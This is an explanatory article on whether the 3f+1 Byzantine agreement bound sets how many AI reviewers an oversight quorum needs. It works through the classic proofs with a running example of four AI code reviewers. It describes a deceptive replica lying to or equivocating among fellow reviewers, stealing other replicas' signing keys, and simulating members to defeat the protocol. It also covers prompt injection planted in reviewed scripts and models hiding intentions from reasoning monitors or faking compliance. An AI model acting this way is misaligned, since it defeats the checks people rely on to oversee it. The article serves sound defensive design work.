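# Does the 3f+1 bound for Byzantine agreement set how many AI replicas an oversight quorum needs?

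## What is an oversight quorum, and why apply a theorem about faulty computers to it?

An oversight quorum is a panel of AI models that judge the same case and whose combined verdict decides whether another AI system may act or release its output. Such panels are usually small, with three to thirteen members according to *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of how to combine the scores of several language-model judges. It is less settled how many members a panel needs when some may be deceptive. Several authors have taken their answer from distributed computing, the study of machines that work together by exchanging messages. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that machines exchanging unsigned messages can agree despite f faulty ones only if there are at least 3f+1 machines in all, which means four machines to tolerate one faulty machine and seven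 to tolerate two.

Suppose a coding agent has written a change to the script that clears old files from a company's database server, and asks to run it. Four AI reviewers, A, B, C and D, read the change and vote "safe" or "unsafe". One of them may be lying, and nobody knows which. This example is close to practice. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) describes quorums of validators that gate the steps of AI software development, and in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) built a prototype in which AI validators vote on changes to cloud infrastructure. Excluding ambiguous scenarios, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes in their tests, and the panel approved 0.3%.

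Each reviewer is a *replica*, meaning one of several AI models, or of several running instances of one model, that receive the same case to judge. There are *n* replicas, here four, of which at most *f*, here one, may be faulty. A *Byzantine fault* is arbitrary misbehaviour by a replica. With such a fault, D may vote "safe" on a change that it has recognized as dangerous, send no vote, or, on a larger panel, coordinate with other faulty replicas. It may also *equivocate*, which means telling different replicas different things about the same matter, such as reporting "safe" to A and "unsafe" to B. These faults don't require a motive, since a damaged circuit can produce the same pattern.

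An *honest replica* follows the protocol (the fixed rules for exchanging and counting votes) and reports its real judgement, even if that judgement is wrong. A is still honest if it votes "safe" because it overlooked a destructive line. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) uses the word in the same way.

*Agreement* means that no two honest members decide differently, so A, B and C all conclude "run" or all conclude "block". *Validity* means that the decision reflects the honest members' inputs, so D alone cannot turn three honest "unsafe" votes into permission. Validity does not guarantee that the decision is true. *Liveness* means that the panel eventually reaches a decision, which D could prevent by staying silent if the rules made everyone wait for four votes. In a *synchronous* system, message delays have a known limit, and once it has passed, A can safely conclude that D has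 sent nothing. In a *partially synchronous* system, the limit holds only from some unknown time on, and until then A cannot tell a silent D from a slow one.

A *trusted counter* is a component or person outside the quorum that receives every vote and that the designers assume counts correctly. In the example, it could be the deployment server that runs the change. Without a trusted counter, the reviewers must establish the result among themselves. A *common cause* is one hidden reason that many replicas fail together, such as shared training data or shared weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). A *failure group* is a set of replicas that one common cause could make faulty at once. If A, B and C are instances of one model and D comes from another developer, A, B and C form a failure group.

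### Flight computers and generals

The theorem came out of aviation research. In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins, and would therefore need constant computer corrections to fly safely. According to Lamport's note on the SIFT project, NASA began funding research on reliability once it was clear that computers were going to fly commercial aircraft. SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance) was the research institute SRI's part of that effort. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a design in which several processors run each critical task, and a processor that needs the result compares the copies and takes the majority, typically two out of three.

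Voting of this kind works when a faulty processor gives all the others the same wrong answer. Clock synchronization exposed a harder failure, in which a faulty clock gives different readings to different processors. The processors had to resynchronize regularly, and the usual method was for each clock to read all the others and set itself to the median. Suppose clock A reads 100, clock B reads 102, and a broken clock C reads 99 to A and 103 to B. A's median of 99, 100 and 102 is its own reading, so it doesn't adjust. B's median of 100, 102 and 103 is also its own reading, so it doesn't adjust either. The two good clocks keep drifting apart until the system fails. A weak electrical pulse that two detectors register at slightly different times is enough to cause this, and Wensley and colleagues reported that no algorithm for three clocks can rule it out.

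They conceded that a component behaving in the worst possible way might seem "unrealistically malicious". They designed for it anyway, because the reliability target was too strict to confirm by testing and they would not let a flight depend on the absence of a failure whose probability nobody could quantify. The same reasoning accounts for much of the theorem's appeal for AI oversight, since nobody has a dependable figure for how often a capable model would deceive its fellow reviewers. Malice is also less far-fetched in such a model than in an aircraft component.

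Pease and colleagues put the problem in general form. Each processor holds a private value, such as a clock or sensor reading. After exchanging messages, all the non-faulty processors must hold the same list of everyone's values, and each non-faulty processor's entry must be its actual value. The non-faulty processors can then reach the same result by applying the same average or majority rule to the list. In his note on the 1980 paper, Lamport writes that engineers had generally assumed three processors were enough to handle one fault. The proof that three are not enough relies on cases where an honest processor cannot work out which of the other two is lying.

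Two years later, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recast the processors as generals besieging a city, some of them traitors, who can communicate only by messenger. Lamport writes in his note on the paper that he thought the "dining philosophers", a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, had received more attention than it deserved because it came with a cute story, and that his own problem needed a story too. He borrowed the generals from an existing puzzle about two commanders whose messengers might never arrive. He first made them Albanian, assuming that Albania was so closed that nobody there would read the paper and take offence. Jack Goldberg, a colleague on SIFT, pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania, so Lamport made the generals Byzantine instead.

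The work behind the story about generals was still concerned with hardware. NASA, the US Army's research office and the Army's missile-defence command paid for it, and its practical examples include radar sites that feed several computers at once. Lamport and colleagues explain that connecting all the computers to a single wire does not guarantee that they read the same value, because a faulty unit can send a marginal signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

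### The proposal to use the bound for AI safety

John deVadoss, a board member of the Global Blockchain Business Council, and Matthias Artzt, a lawyer at Deutsche Bank, applied the idea to AI safety in an architecture published in April 2025. They do not want safety to depend on making any single model safe. *AI safety*, their short article for lawyers, describes weaknesses in each of the standard methods. Attackers get around a model's trained refusals with prompt injection, which plants instructions in the text the model reads. Output filters cover only part of the behaviour they are meant to catch. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system stays within limits, yields only probabilities for language models. A second model that monitors the first one's written reasoning must itself resist manipulation, and too much pressure on that reasoning can lead the first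 model to hide its intentions. Artzt and deVadoss also cite research in which models pretended to comply with safety rules.

These are reasonable grounds for not trusting one model, but they also apply to the members of a quorum. He and Yu list an instruction hidden in the proposed change among the attacks on their own prototype. Every validator has to read the change to judge it, so in the example, one comment planted in the script would reach A, B, C and D.

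The architecture of deVadoss and Artzt replaces a single model with 3f+1 modules to tolerate f faults, so tolerating one fault takes four modules. All receive the same input, and the system acts only when 2f+1 of them (three out of four) agree on an output. Their examples range from a self-driving car to an assistant that compares several draft answers before the user sees any, and sets aside a draft containing forbidden material that the others avoided. The voting follows PBFT, the protocol from *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which made this kind of replication fast enough for ordinary networked services. The journal version of the paper gives the limit as (n−1)/3 faulty replicas out of n, rounded down. Applied to the usual sizes of AI panels, this formula means that a panel of three could tolerate no faulty members and a panel of thirteen could tolerate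 four.

The modules should also differ in algorithm, architecture and training data, and ideally come from different vendors, because a single flaw that makes more than f modules fail together voids the guarantee. How independently AI models from different vendors fail has to be tested by experiment. As a precedent, deVadoss and Artzt cite the Space Shuttle, whose four primary computers ran identical software while a fifth, with independently written software, stood by as a backup. They acknowledge that tolerating even one fault takes roughly four times the computation, that the rounds of voting add delay, and that the voting logic can have bugs of its own.

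They offer an architecture and an argument, but they report no experiment with a deliberately faulty module in the panel and no measured error rate. They close by suggesting further research, including on automatic ways to produce diverse models and on weighting votes by each model's confidence.

Not every proposal that distrusts a single model uses the 3f+1 bound. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) checks several models against one another by comparing the probabilities they assign to an output. With two models, the chance of an unsafe output is at most some multiple of the safer model's chance, and the system may decline to answer when the models have too little in common. One good model in the group can therefore be enough, provided that it is very unlikely to produce unsafe outputs.

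### Agreement, truth and the number of liars

In arguing for 3f+1, deVadoss and Artzt treat three questions as one: whether the members agree with each other, whether their verdict is true, and whether at most f of them lie. In the case of the four reviewers, the answers to these questions differ.

Pease and colleagues proved their theorem about agreement, which matters when honest members act separately on their conclusions. Suppose A, B and C each control one of the company's servers. D might tell them different things and so get the change to run on one server but not the others, which could do more damage than applying either decision everywhere. If one deployment server instead collects the four votes and acts alone, D cannot cause this split, and it is no longer obvious why a fourth reviewer is needed.

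Agreement does not guarantee a correct verdict. Lamport and colleagues warned that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution can only ensure that all processors use the same values. They also noted that majority voting relies on non-faulty processors producing the same output from the same input. Flight computers running the same program do this, but language models reviewing code may not. Two honest reviewers can disagree about the same change, or make the same mistake.

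*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, by He and Yu, describes such a case. An agent trying to free disk space finds a folder named "active" among the backups, takes the word to mean backups still in preparation, and decides to delete the contents. The folder holds the only usable restore points. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, so a conventional consensus protocol would copy the deletion to every machine. If A, B and C all misread the folder name in the same way, they honestly vote "safe" and the company loses its backups. *The Honest Quorum Problem*, also by He and Yu, treats agreement on a verdict and the correctness of that verdict as separate properties, each with its own conditions. DeVadoss and Artzt accept that modules with a shared bias could consistently agree on a bad decision, but they present this as a limitation to be offset by good training. Shared bias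 is a more central problem for a panel whose whole task is to judge whether code is safe.

The theorem assumes a limit on the number of faulty members rather than proving one. Pease and colleagues begin with processors of which "it is known that no more than m are faulty" (their m is the f used here), and voting cannot confirm this. The SIFT engineers had grounds for the assumption because they estimated failure rates from the number of components in each processor, and the physical design kept a fault in one unit from spreading to the next. Castro and Liskov also assumed that machines fail independently, and advised running different software on each so that the assumption would hold under attack. The designer of an AI panel has no component counts from which to estimate failure rates. If A, B and C share weights, one common cause can make all three faulty on a panel designed to tolerate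 one faulty member. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists as an open problem what should replace the fixed one-third limit when validators have their own error rate and are also exposed to adversaries.

Published designs already differ on the number for this reason. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) starts from the same theorem but treats model errors as non-malicious, like crashes, so it requires 2f+1 agents, or three instead of four to tolerate one fault. The comparison with crashes is loose, since a crashed machine stops responding while a mistaken model gives a wrong answer. Still, the disagreement is fundamentally about purpose, because the number of reviewers the code change needs depends on whether the quorum must secure agreement among its members, a true verdict, or protection against a given number of liars.

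## Why does agreement without signatures need more than three times as many members as liars?

Without a trusted counter, each panel member has to tally the votes itself, using only those it has heard. The honest members need identical lists of votes, so Lamport and colleagues have them agree on one member's vote at a time. That member is the *commander*, and the other n−1 members are *lieutenants*, who must agree on what the commander sent. The four reviewers in the earlier example would run this procedure four times, with A, B, C and D each acting as commander for its own vote.

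The paper sets two requirements, the interactive consistency conditions:

- IC1: all honest lieutenants settle on the same value.
- IC2: if the commander is honest, every honest lieutenant settles on the value it sent.

IC1 is agreement and IC2 is validity, both applied to a single vote. Lamport and colleagues reason that when both hold, a few traitors can swing a majority only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is less reassuring for a panel of code reviewers, because when the honest ones are divided over a script that deletes backups, one of the two answers is still wrong.

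The paper also makes three assumptions about messages:

- A1: every message arrives exactly as its sender sent it.
- A2: the receiver of a message knows who sent it.
- A3: members can detect that a message is missing.

Under A1 and A2, a liar cannot tamper with other members' messages or impersonate them. A3 requires the system to be synchronous and the members' clocks to roughly agree. All three assumptions help the honest members, so a proof that those members still fail is a stronger result than it would be without them.

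Nothing in the list prevents a member from misreporting what another member told it. Lamport and colleagues call such messages *oral*, meaning that the sender controls their entire content, so when C tells B what A said, B can't check whether the report is accurate. If A signed its messages, B could detect any change C made to them.

### Three members and one liar

Suppose the panel consists of A, B and C, with A as commander. A sends its vote to B and C, which then send each other reports of what they received.

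Suppose A is honest and votes "safe", while C is lying. B hears "safe" from A, but C tells B that A said "unsafe". IC2 requires B to settle on "safe", because A is the commander and is honest.

Now let A be the liar and C be honest. A sends "safe" to B and "unsafe" to C, and C truthfully tells B that it received "unsafe". B has received the same two messages as when C was lying, so it can't tell the two cases apart and must again settle on "safe".

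C has the same problem. It has heard "unsafe" from A and "safe" from B, just as it would have if A had honestly voted "unsafe" and B had lied. In that case IC2 would require C to settle on "unsafe", and because C can't tell the cases apart, it must do the same here. B and C are both honest but have settled on different values, which violates IC1.

B and C could instead follow a cautious rule that treats any conflict as "unsafe". They would then agree when A lies. But when A honestly votes "safe", a single lie from C could make B record "unsafe", which violates IC2. A would still have "safe" on its own list, so A and B, both honest, would count different votes. The designer of an oversight panel might accept some false alarms, but this rule also lets honest members reach different decisions.

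The difficulty extends to any larger panel whose members can be split into three groups of at most f, since any one group could consist entirely of liars. Lamport and colleagues prove this by simulation. If a protocol let six members tolerate two liars, three members could use it to tolerate one. Member A would simulate the six-member panel's commander and one lieutenant, while B and C would simulate two lieutenants each. If one of the three is a liar, at most two of the six simulated members misbehave, which the protocol tolerates by assumption. Each honest member then adopts the value that its simulated lieutenants settle on. The three members would thus reach agreement despite one liar, which is impossible for three members, so the six-member protocol cannot exist.

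The same argument works for every panel of three to 3f members, because three members can divide the simulation so that each runs at most f programs. Panels of five and six therefore tolerate no more liars than a panel of four.

### A proof that covers every protocol

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be "very suspicious" of the informal argument about three members, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. The warning was justified. In 1988, researchers who formally verified an algorithm for synchronizing clocks despite Byzantine faults found several mistakes in its published analysis.

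The informal argument is incomplete because it considers only one exchange of reports. In a longer protocol, B and C might question each other for many rounds, and a liar might contradict itself. A proof has to cover every possible protocol. Pease and colleagues gave one in 1980 that holds even if the members exchange messages forever. It specifies, message by message, how a group of liars can leave two honest groups with incompatible beliefs.

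*Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a simpler proof method. *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (Roughgarden, 2021) presents it for one commander and two lieutenants.

Suppose a protocol lets three members tolerate one liar. It has one program for the commander A and one each for B and C. We install each program on two machines and call the second set A′, B′ and C′. We then link the six machines in a ring, in the order A, B, C′, A′, B′, C and back to A. Each machine has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds. B, for example, is linked to A and C′, which look to B like an ordinary A and an ordinary C. We give A the value "safe" and A′ the value "unsafe", then start all six machines, none of which lies. Although the protocol wasn't designed for this arrangement, each program has everything it needs to run, so the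 experiment must have some outcome.

We can work out what B does by comparing the ring with an ordinary panel in which A and B are honest and C is faulty. C can run the ring's other four programs (C, B′, A′ and C′) on its own machine. It sends A whatever the simulated C would send, sends B whatever the simulated C′ would send, and feeds their replies back into the simulation. A and B receive exactly the messages they would receive in the ring, so they behave as they do there. In the ordinary panel, A is an honest commander with the value "safe", so IC2 requires B to settle on "safe". B must therefore settle on "safe" in the ring as well.

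The same comparison works for two other pairs of neighbours:

| Honest pair | Faulty member | Programs it simulates | Condition that applies | Result in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | C, B′, A′, C′ | IC2 | B settles on "safe" |
| A′ and C′ | B | B′, C, A, B | IC2 | C′ settles on "unsafe" |
| B and C′ | A | A, C, B′, A′ | IC1 | B and C′ settle on the same value |

No outcome satisfies all three rows, so the protocol cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on how the programs work, so it applies to all of them, however many rounds they use.

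The proof also shows how a faulty commander can lie under any protocol without signatures. The commander runs several copies of the protocol itself and shows each lieutenant a different commander that appears honest. According to *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n≤3f* (2019), a post on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts, the liars must be able to simulate n+f members to do this, which makes four when n is three and f is one. The proof fails when members use signatures, because a liar cannot sign messages on behalf of the honest members it is simulating.

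### Four members and one liar

With a fourth member, the problem becomes solvable. Lamport and colleagues give an algorithm called OM(1), for "oral messages". The commander sends its value to every lieutenant, and each lieutenant reports the value it received to the others. Each then holds three values, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and takes the majority. A lieutenant that receives no value uses a default, which is "retreat" in the paper. For the reviewers, "unsafe" would be the natural choice.

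Suppose A is commander and honestly votes "unsafe", while D tells the others that A said "safe". The procedure takes nine messages, one in each filled cell between the first and last columns:

| Receiver | Directly from A | B's report | C's report | D's report | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | unsafe | | unsafe | safe (a lie) | unsafe |
| C | unsafe | unsafe | | safe (a lie) | unsafe |
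| D | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | | (faulty) |

B and C each hold two "unsafe" values against one "safe", so they settle on what A sent, and both conditions hold.

When D's own vote is in question, D is the commander. Suppose it sends "safe" to A and C but "unsafe" to B:

| Receiver | Directly from D | A's report | B's report | C's report | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | | unsafe | safe | safe |
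| B | unsafe | safe | | safe | safe |
| C | safe | safe | unsafe | | safe |

A, B and C report honestly, so they all get the same three values, two "safe" and one "unsafe", and take the same majority. If D had sent C nothing, C would have used and reported "unsafe", and all three would have settled on "unsafe". IC2 doesn't apply to a lying commander, so either result is acceptable as long as A, B and C share it. After all four votes, the honest reviewers hold identical lists. If A, B and C all voted "unsafe", the lists contain at least three "unsafe" votes, and all three reviewers block the change.

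B can settle on the correct answer without finding out who lied. When A is commander, B sees two "unsafe" values and a "safe" from D. Either D is lying, or A sent "safe" to D and D is reporting it faithfully. With three members, this kind of uncertainty made agreement impossible because the two possibilities called for different answers, but with four, "unsafe" is correct in both. If D is lying, A sent "unsafe". If A is lying, C and D hold the same three values as B and will also settle on "unsafe". Pease and colleagues note that their algorithm does not need to reveal which processors are faulty.

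### Several liars

With two liars, one round of reports is no longer enough. A lying lieutenant can tell one colleague that the commander said "safe" and another that it said "unsafe", while the commander itself may also be lying. The general algorithm, OM(m), treats each report as a new instance of the original problem:

1. The commander sends its value to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant acts as commander in a smaller run, OM(m−1), to send the value it received to the remaining lieutenants.
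3. Each lieutenant takes the majority of the values it has obtained, its own included.

In OM(0), the simplest version, the commander sends a value and the lieutenants use what they receive. To tolerate f liars, the panel runs OM(f) with at least 3f+1 members. Each additional liar adds a layer of reporting to the messages, as in "C says that B says that A said 'unsafe'".

A panel of seven with two liars shows why this works. If the commander is a liar, the six lieutenants include only one other liar, so they face an easier problem. Each report is a run of OM(1) among those six, and OM(1) needs only four members to handle one liar. All the honest lieutenants therefore obtain the same six values and take the same majority.

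If the commander is honest, both liars are among the six lieutenants. Six members cannot solve the full problem with two liars, but here they only need to deliver an honest sender's value. Lamport and colleagues prove that OM(m) does this despite k liars whenever n is greater than 2k+m. Each honest lieutenant reports the commander's value by running OM(1) among the six, so n=6, k=2 and m=1. Since 6 is greater than 5, the report reaches every other honest lieutenant correctly. The four honest reports of the true value then outnumber the two liars' reports.

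OM(f) takes f+1 rounds of messages. Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that any solution able to cope with f liars may need this many, so a better algorithm could not guarantee to finish sooner. For the number of messages they give the product (n−1)(n−2)…(n−m−1), with m equal to f. This comes to 3×2=6 for a panel of four and 6×5×4=120 for a panel of seven. The product covers only the last round, so the totals are somewhat higher:

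| n | f | Rounds | Messages in last round | Messages for one member's vote | Messages for all members' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 36 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 120 | 156 | 1,092 |
| 13 | 4 | 5 | 95,040 | 108,384 | 1,408,992 |

Members can run all the votes in parallel, so the number of rounds stays the same, and they can combine many small messages into one. The rapid growth in messages is also particular to OM(m). Graham and Yao (1989), in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements*, credit Dolev and Strong with protocols for the same problem in which the number of messages grows only polynomially with n. Those protocols still need just as many members.

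### Asking for less

Allowing approximate agreement does not remove the problem. Lamport and colleagues tested this with generals who need only attack at about the same time. The commander sends a time, and all loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another. If the commander is loyal, they must also attack within ten minutes of the time in the order.

If three generals could do this despite one traitor, they could use the method to agree exactly on whether to attack. The commander sends 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settles on a time of 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant who settles on a time in between asks whether the other has already decided, copies that decision if there is one, and otherwise retreats.

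If the commander is loyal, a loyal lieutenant always arrives at a time within ten minutes of the right one and decides at once. If the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times are at most ten minutes apart, so one cannot have 1:10 or earlier while the other has 1:50 or later. They therefore make the same decision, either immediately or after at least one asks the other. This would solve the original problem for three generals, which is impossible, so three generals cannot reach approximate agreement either. The simulation argument extends the result to any n of 3f or fewer. The same limit therefore applies to a panel whose members exchange risk scores from 0 to 100 and only need to finish within ten points of one another.

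Allowing members to abstain does not lower the number needed either. In *crusader agreement*, a weaker problem introduced by the computer scientist Danny Dolev, an honest member may answer "undecided". But one honest member may not answer 1 while another answers 0, and if all honest members start with the same value, they must all output it. Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader agreement with ≤1/3 error is impossible for n≤3f* (2021) uses the ring to show that even crusader agreement is impossible with 3f or fewer members. With more than 3f members, abstention does save time, because crusader agreement takes a fixed number of rounds, however large f is.

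Randomization can turn certain failure into probable success, because a liar cannot predict a coin toss, but the chance of failure remains high. Suppose a randomized protocol for three members fails with probability at most ε, whatever the liar does. In the ring, B then settles on "safe" and C′ settles on "unsafe", each with probability at least 1−ε, so both happen with probability at least 1−2ε. But B and C′ also correspond to two honest lieutenants in an ordinary panel, who may disagree with probability at most ε. So 1−2ε cannot exceed ε, and ε must be at least one third.

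This matches a limit that Anna Karlin and Andrew Yao proved in unpublished work. Graham and Yao report that no protocol can succeed with probability above 2/3 once a third or more of the members may be faulty, and that three members, one of them a liar, can reach exactly 2/3. That result assumes that all members send their messages at the same time in each round. Graham and Yao let the liar read the honest members' messages for the current round before writing its own, as a replica could if the panel spoke in turn. The best possible probability of success for three members then falls to (√5−1)/2, or about 0.618.

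In their protocol for reaching 0.618, A sends its vote to B and C. B keeps that value with probability 0.618 and otherwise switches to the opposite one, then tells C the result. If the messages from A and B match, C adopts that value. If they differ, C keeps A's value with probability 0.618 and otherwise takes the opposite. When A lies by sending different values, B and C disagree only if both keep what A sent them, which happens with probability 0.618², or 0.382. When C lies, B settles on the right value as long as it doesn't switch, which has probability 0.618.

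B's random switching makes even an entirely honest panel fail 38% of the time. Repeating the protocol and taking the majority result would not help, because the repeated procedure is itself a protocol and the same limit applies to it. For larger panels, Graham and Yao show, in a restricted model with one round of broadcasts, that the best achievable probability of success falls towards zero as the proportion of liars approaches the whole panel.

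### What the bound rules out

The bound applies only to protocols that must satisfy termination, agreement and validity together. Roughgarden points out that any two of these are easy to achieve. For example, a panel whose members block every change will always terminate and agree, however many liars it has, but it fails validity because it ignores its reviewers' votes.

The theorem shows that f liars have some strategy for defeating any protocol that must meet all the requirements with 3f or fewer members. That strategy may be hard to carry out. In the ring proof, the faulty member has to know the protocol, run four programs in step with the real exchange, and hold two conversations without mixing them up. An AI replica with the protocol's code could do this mechanically if the members only exchanged votes. This would be harder if they argued in free text, because the replica would have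 to imitate how the other members reason.

Many liars will tell every member the same thing. Such a liar may vote wrongly, but it causes no disagreement, even on a panel of three. So when a panel below the bound reaches agreement in an experiment despite its liars, this is evidence about how those liars behaved and doesn't contradict the theorem. With 3f+1 members, OM(f) works against every strategy, including those no experimenter has tried, provided there are at most f liars, assumptions A1 to A3 hold and the honest members follow the protocol exactly.

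## When do signatures, timing or a shared record change the number?

The 3f+1 bound for unsigned messages holds because a member that receives two versions of another member's vote cannot tell who lied. A designer can remove that uncertainty by having members sign their messages, by having everyone read the votes from one shared record, or by giving each member a tamper-resistant device that certifies only one version of each message. The number of members the panel then needs depends on whether honest members can tell a silent member from a slow one, and on whether they must agree only on what one member said or on a verdict that reflects their own votes.

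### Signed messages

Lamport and colleagues add a fourth assumption to A1, A2 and A3:

- A4(a): nobody can forge an honest member's signature, and members can detect any change to the contents of its signed messages.
- A4(b): anyone can verify a member's signature.

A4 does not protect the signatures of liars, who may share their keys and sign for one another.

The algorithm SM(m), for "signed messages", uses this assumption. Suppose A is the commander of a three-member panel and is lying. It sends a signed "safe" to B and a signed "unsafe" to C. B and C forward these messages to each other, so both have the two values with A's signature on each. Only A could have signed them, so B and C know that A lied. They then agree by applying the same fixed rule, such as choosing "unsafe" unless they have exactly one value.

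Now suppose A honestly votes "safe" and C is the liar. C cannot forge A's signature on an "unsafe" vote, so the worst it can do is forward nothing. B receives only A's "safe" vote and records "safe", as validity requires. Treating any conflict as "unsafe" failed without signatures because C could invent a conflict, which only the commander can do when votes are signed.

A liar can still exploit the last round. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) describes a commander, A, that sends nothing in the first round and then sends its signed vote to B alone in the second and last round. B accepts the vote but has no round left to forward it, so C never sees it. Members can prevent this by accepting a vote in the second round only if another member has signed it too. If A is the only liar, that other signer is honest and has already sent the vote to everyone.

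Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, extend this rule to any number of liars. In round k, a member accepts a value only if it carries k different signatures, starting with the commander's. The member then signs the value and forwards it. The procedure lasts f+1 rounds. A value that arrives before the last round reaches everyone because its recipient still has time to pass it on. A value that arrives in the last round carries f+1 signatures, at least one of them from an honest member who has already passed it on. All honest members therefore finish with the same evidence.

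This argument doesn't rely on a majority, so it holds however many members lie. The problem is trivial unless at least two honest members could disagree, so with f liars the smallest panel of interest has f+2 members, which is three for one liar and four for two.

Signatures also reduce the number of messages. Each member forwards at most two values, because two are enough to prove that the commander lied. On a panel of thirteen, one member's vote therefore takes at most 312 messages (thirteen senders, twelve receivers, two values), compared with 108,384 under OM(4). However, Dolev and Strong proved that f+1 rounds are still necessary in the worst case with signatures, even if faulty members do nothing worse than fail to relay messages.

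### A verdict that reflects the honest votes

Signed broadcast gives every honest member the same list of votes, but liars may have cast most of them. Suppose two of the four code reviewers may lie. Three situations show why no protocol can then guarantee both agreement and a verdict that follows the honest votes:

1. A and B are honest and judge the change "unsafe". C and D are liars who behave exactly like honest members that judged it "safe". Validity requires A and B to decide "unsafe".
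2. C and D are honest and judge the change "safe", while A and B are liars who behave like honest members that judged it "unsafe". Validity requires C and D to decide "safe".
3. All four are honest, with A and B judging "unsafe" and C and D judging "safe". A and B see what they saw in the first situation and decide "unsafe". C and D see what they saw in the second and decide "safe". The honest members disagree.

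Nobody in these situations forges a message or sends conflicting messages to different members, so signatures do not help. The honest members must outnumber the liars, so n must be at least 2f+1. In a synchronous system, 2f+1 members are also enough. The members broadcast their signed votes and take the majority, and if the f+1 honest members all vote the same way, they outvote the f liars.

Some summaries of the theory say, without qualification, that signatures allow agreement with any number of liars. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) explains that, when each member starts with its own value, this is true only if a separate "general" hands out and signs the starting values. A deployment server could sign the script that the reviewers read, but it could not sign their judgements in advance, because each judgement comes from the reviewer.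 An oversight quorum therefore normally needs the larger number.

Some protocols for panels of 2f+1 are faster than the Dolev-Strong procedure when f is large. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* gives one that finishes in ten rounds on average, however large f is, if the set of liars is fixed in advance. AI panels are usually too small to benefit, since Dolev-Strong takes only seven rounds for thirteen members with six liars.

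An honest majority also matters to anyone who reads the result afterwards. The Dolev-Strong rule depends on when a message arrived, and Decentralized Thoughts points out that a member cannot prove this later to someone who was offline, so an engineer checking the panel's decision the next morning cannot apply the rule. If n is at least 2f+1, the engineer can ask every member for the outcome and accept the answer that f+1 of them give, since at least one of those members is honest.

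### What an AI replica's signature proves

A language model produces text, and the software around it usually computes the signature, holds the secret key and carries the messages. A valid signature on A's "safe" therefore shows that the verdict came from the program that runs A, but not that A sincerely judged the change to be safe. If D lies in its verdict, the signature can still be valid.

A faulty member can also reuse any signature it has already seen. Lamport and colleagues therefore warn that no member should sign the same message twice, and they recommend adding sequence numbers to prevent it. If A's signed message contained only the word "safe", D could attach last week's copy to today's script. The signed text should include a case number and a digital fingerprint of the script under review.

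The keys are a more serious weakness when replicas can run commands. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) explicitly assumes that an adversary does not know an honest member's secret key. If D can open the file that holds A's key, A4 no longer holds for A. D can then sign as two members, so a panel designed to tolerate one liar in effect has two. If all the keys sit in a directory that every replica can read, one liar can sign for the whole panel. Hiding the file does not help if D can still get a shared signing service to sign in A's name.

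Stutsman's lecture slides, *Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describe a recovery procedure that addresses a similar risk in ordinary replicated systems. A secure co-processor stores each machine's private key, and the machine regularly restarts from read-only memory and replaces its other secret keys. For an AI panel, the equivalent would be a separate signing process for each replica. It would accept verdicts only from that replica, and no replica could inspect or alter it.

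An encrypted connection between two replicas, A and B, is not a substitute for signatures. It typically relies on a secret that both share, so B can know that a message came from A but cannot prove this to C, because B could have produced the message's authentication code itself. This satisfies A2 but not A4. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* uses shared-secret codes for most messages because they were about a thousand times faster to compute. On a 200 MHz processor, a signature took 43 milliseconds and a code about 10 microseconds. That difference is negligible for a reviewer that spends several seconds reading a script, so speed is little reason for an AI panel to do without signatures.

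Signed messages also make broken connections less of a problem. Under OM(m), a failed line counts towards the f faults. A modified SM(m) can send a message through other members, since none of them can alter it unnoticed, and it works as long as a chain of honest members connects each honest pair. This advantage disappears if one program carries all the panel's messages, because that program can block them all.

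### When messages may be late

These savings depend on deadlines, because a member has to know when each round has ended. In a partially synchronous system, a member doesn't know this, and Dwork and colleagues proved that the minimum then returns to 3f+1, even if every message carries an unforgeable signature.

Their argument is easiest to follow with three members, where A and C are honest and B is lying. A judges the change "safe", C judges it "unsafe", and the network delays every message between them. A hears nothing from C, which may have crashed, so A must eventually decide from B's messages alone. B behaves towards A like an honest member that judged "safe". A cannot distinguish this from a case where all three members are honest and judged "safe" but C's messages are slow, so it has to decide "safe". Meanwhile, B behaves towards C like an honest member that judged "unsafe", and C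 decides "unsafe" for the same reason. When the delayed messages arrive, B's signatures on its conflicting messages prove that it lied, but A and C have already acted.

A short calculation gives the number for panels of any size. The quorum, q, is the number of matching votes a member needs before it decides.

- Up to f members may stay silent forever, so the panel cannot require more votes than the others can supply. Therefore q ≤ n−f.
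- Any two quorums have at least 2q−n members in common. If all of these could be liars, they could support "safe" in one quorum and "unsafe" in the other. At least one must be honest, so 2q−n > f.

Since q is at most n−f, the overlap 2q−n is at most n−2f. It follows that n−2f > f, and so n > 3f.

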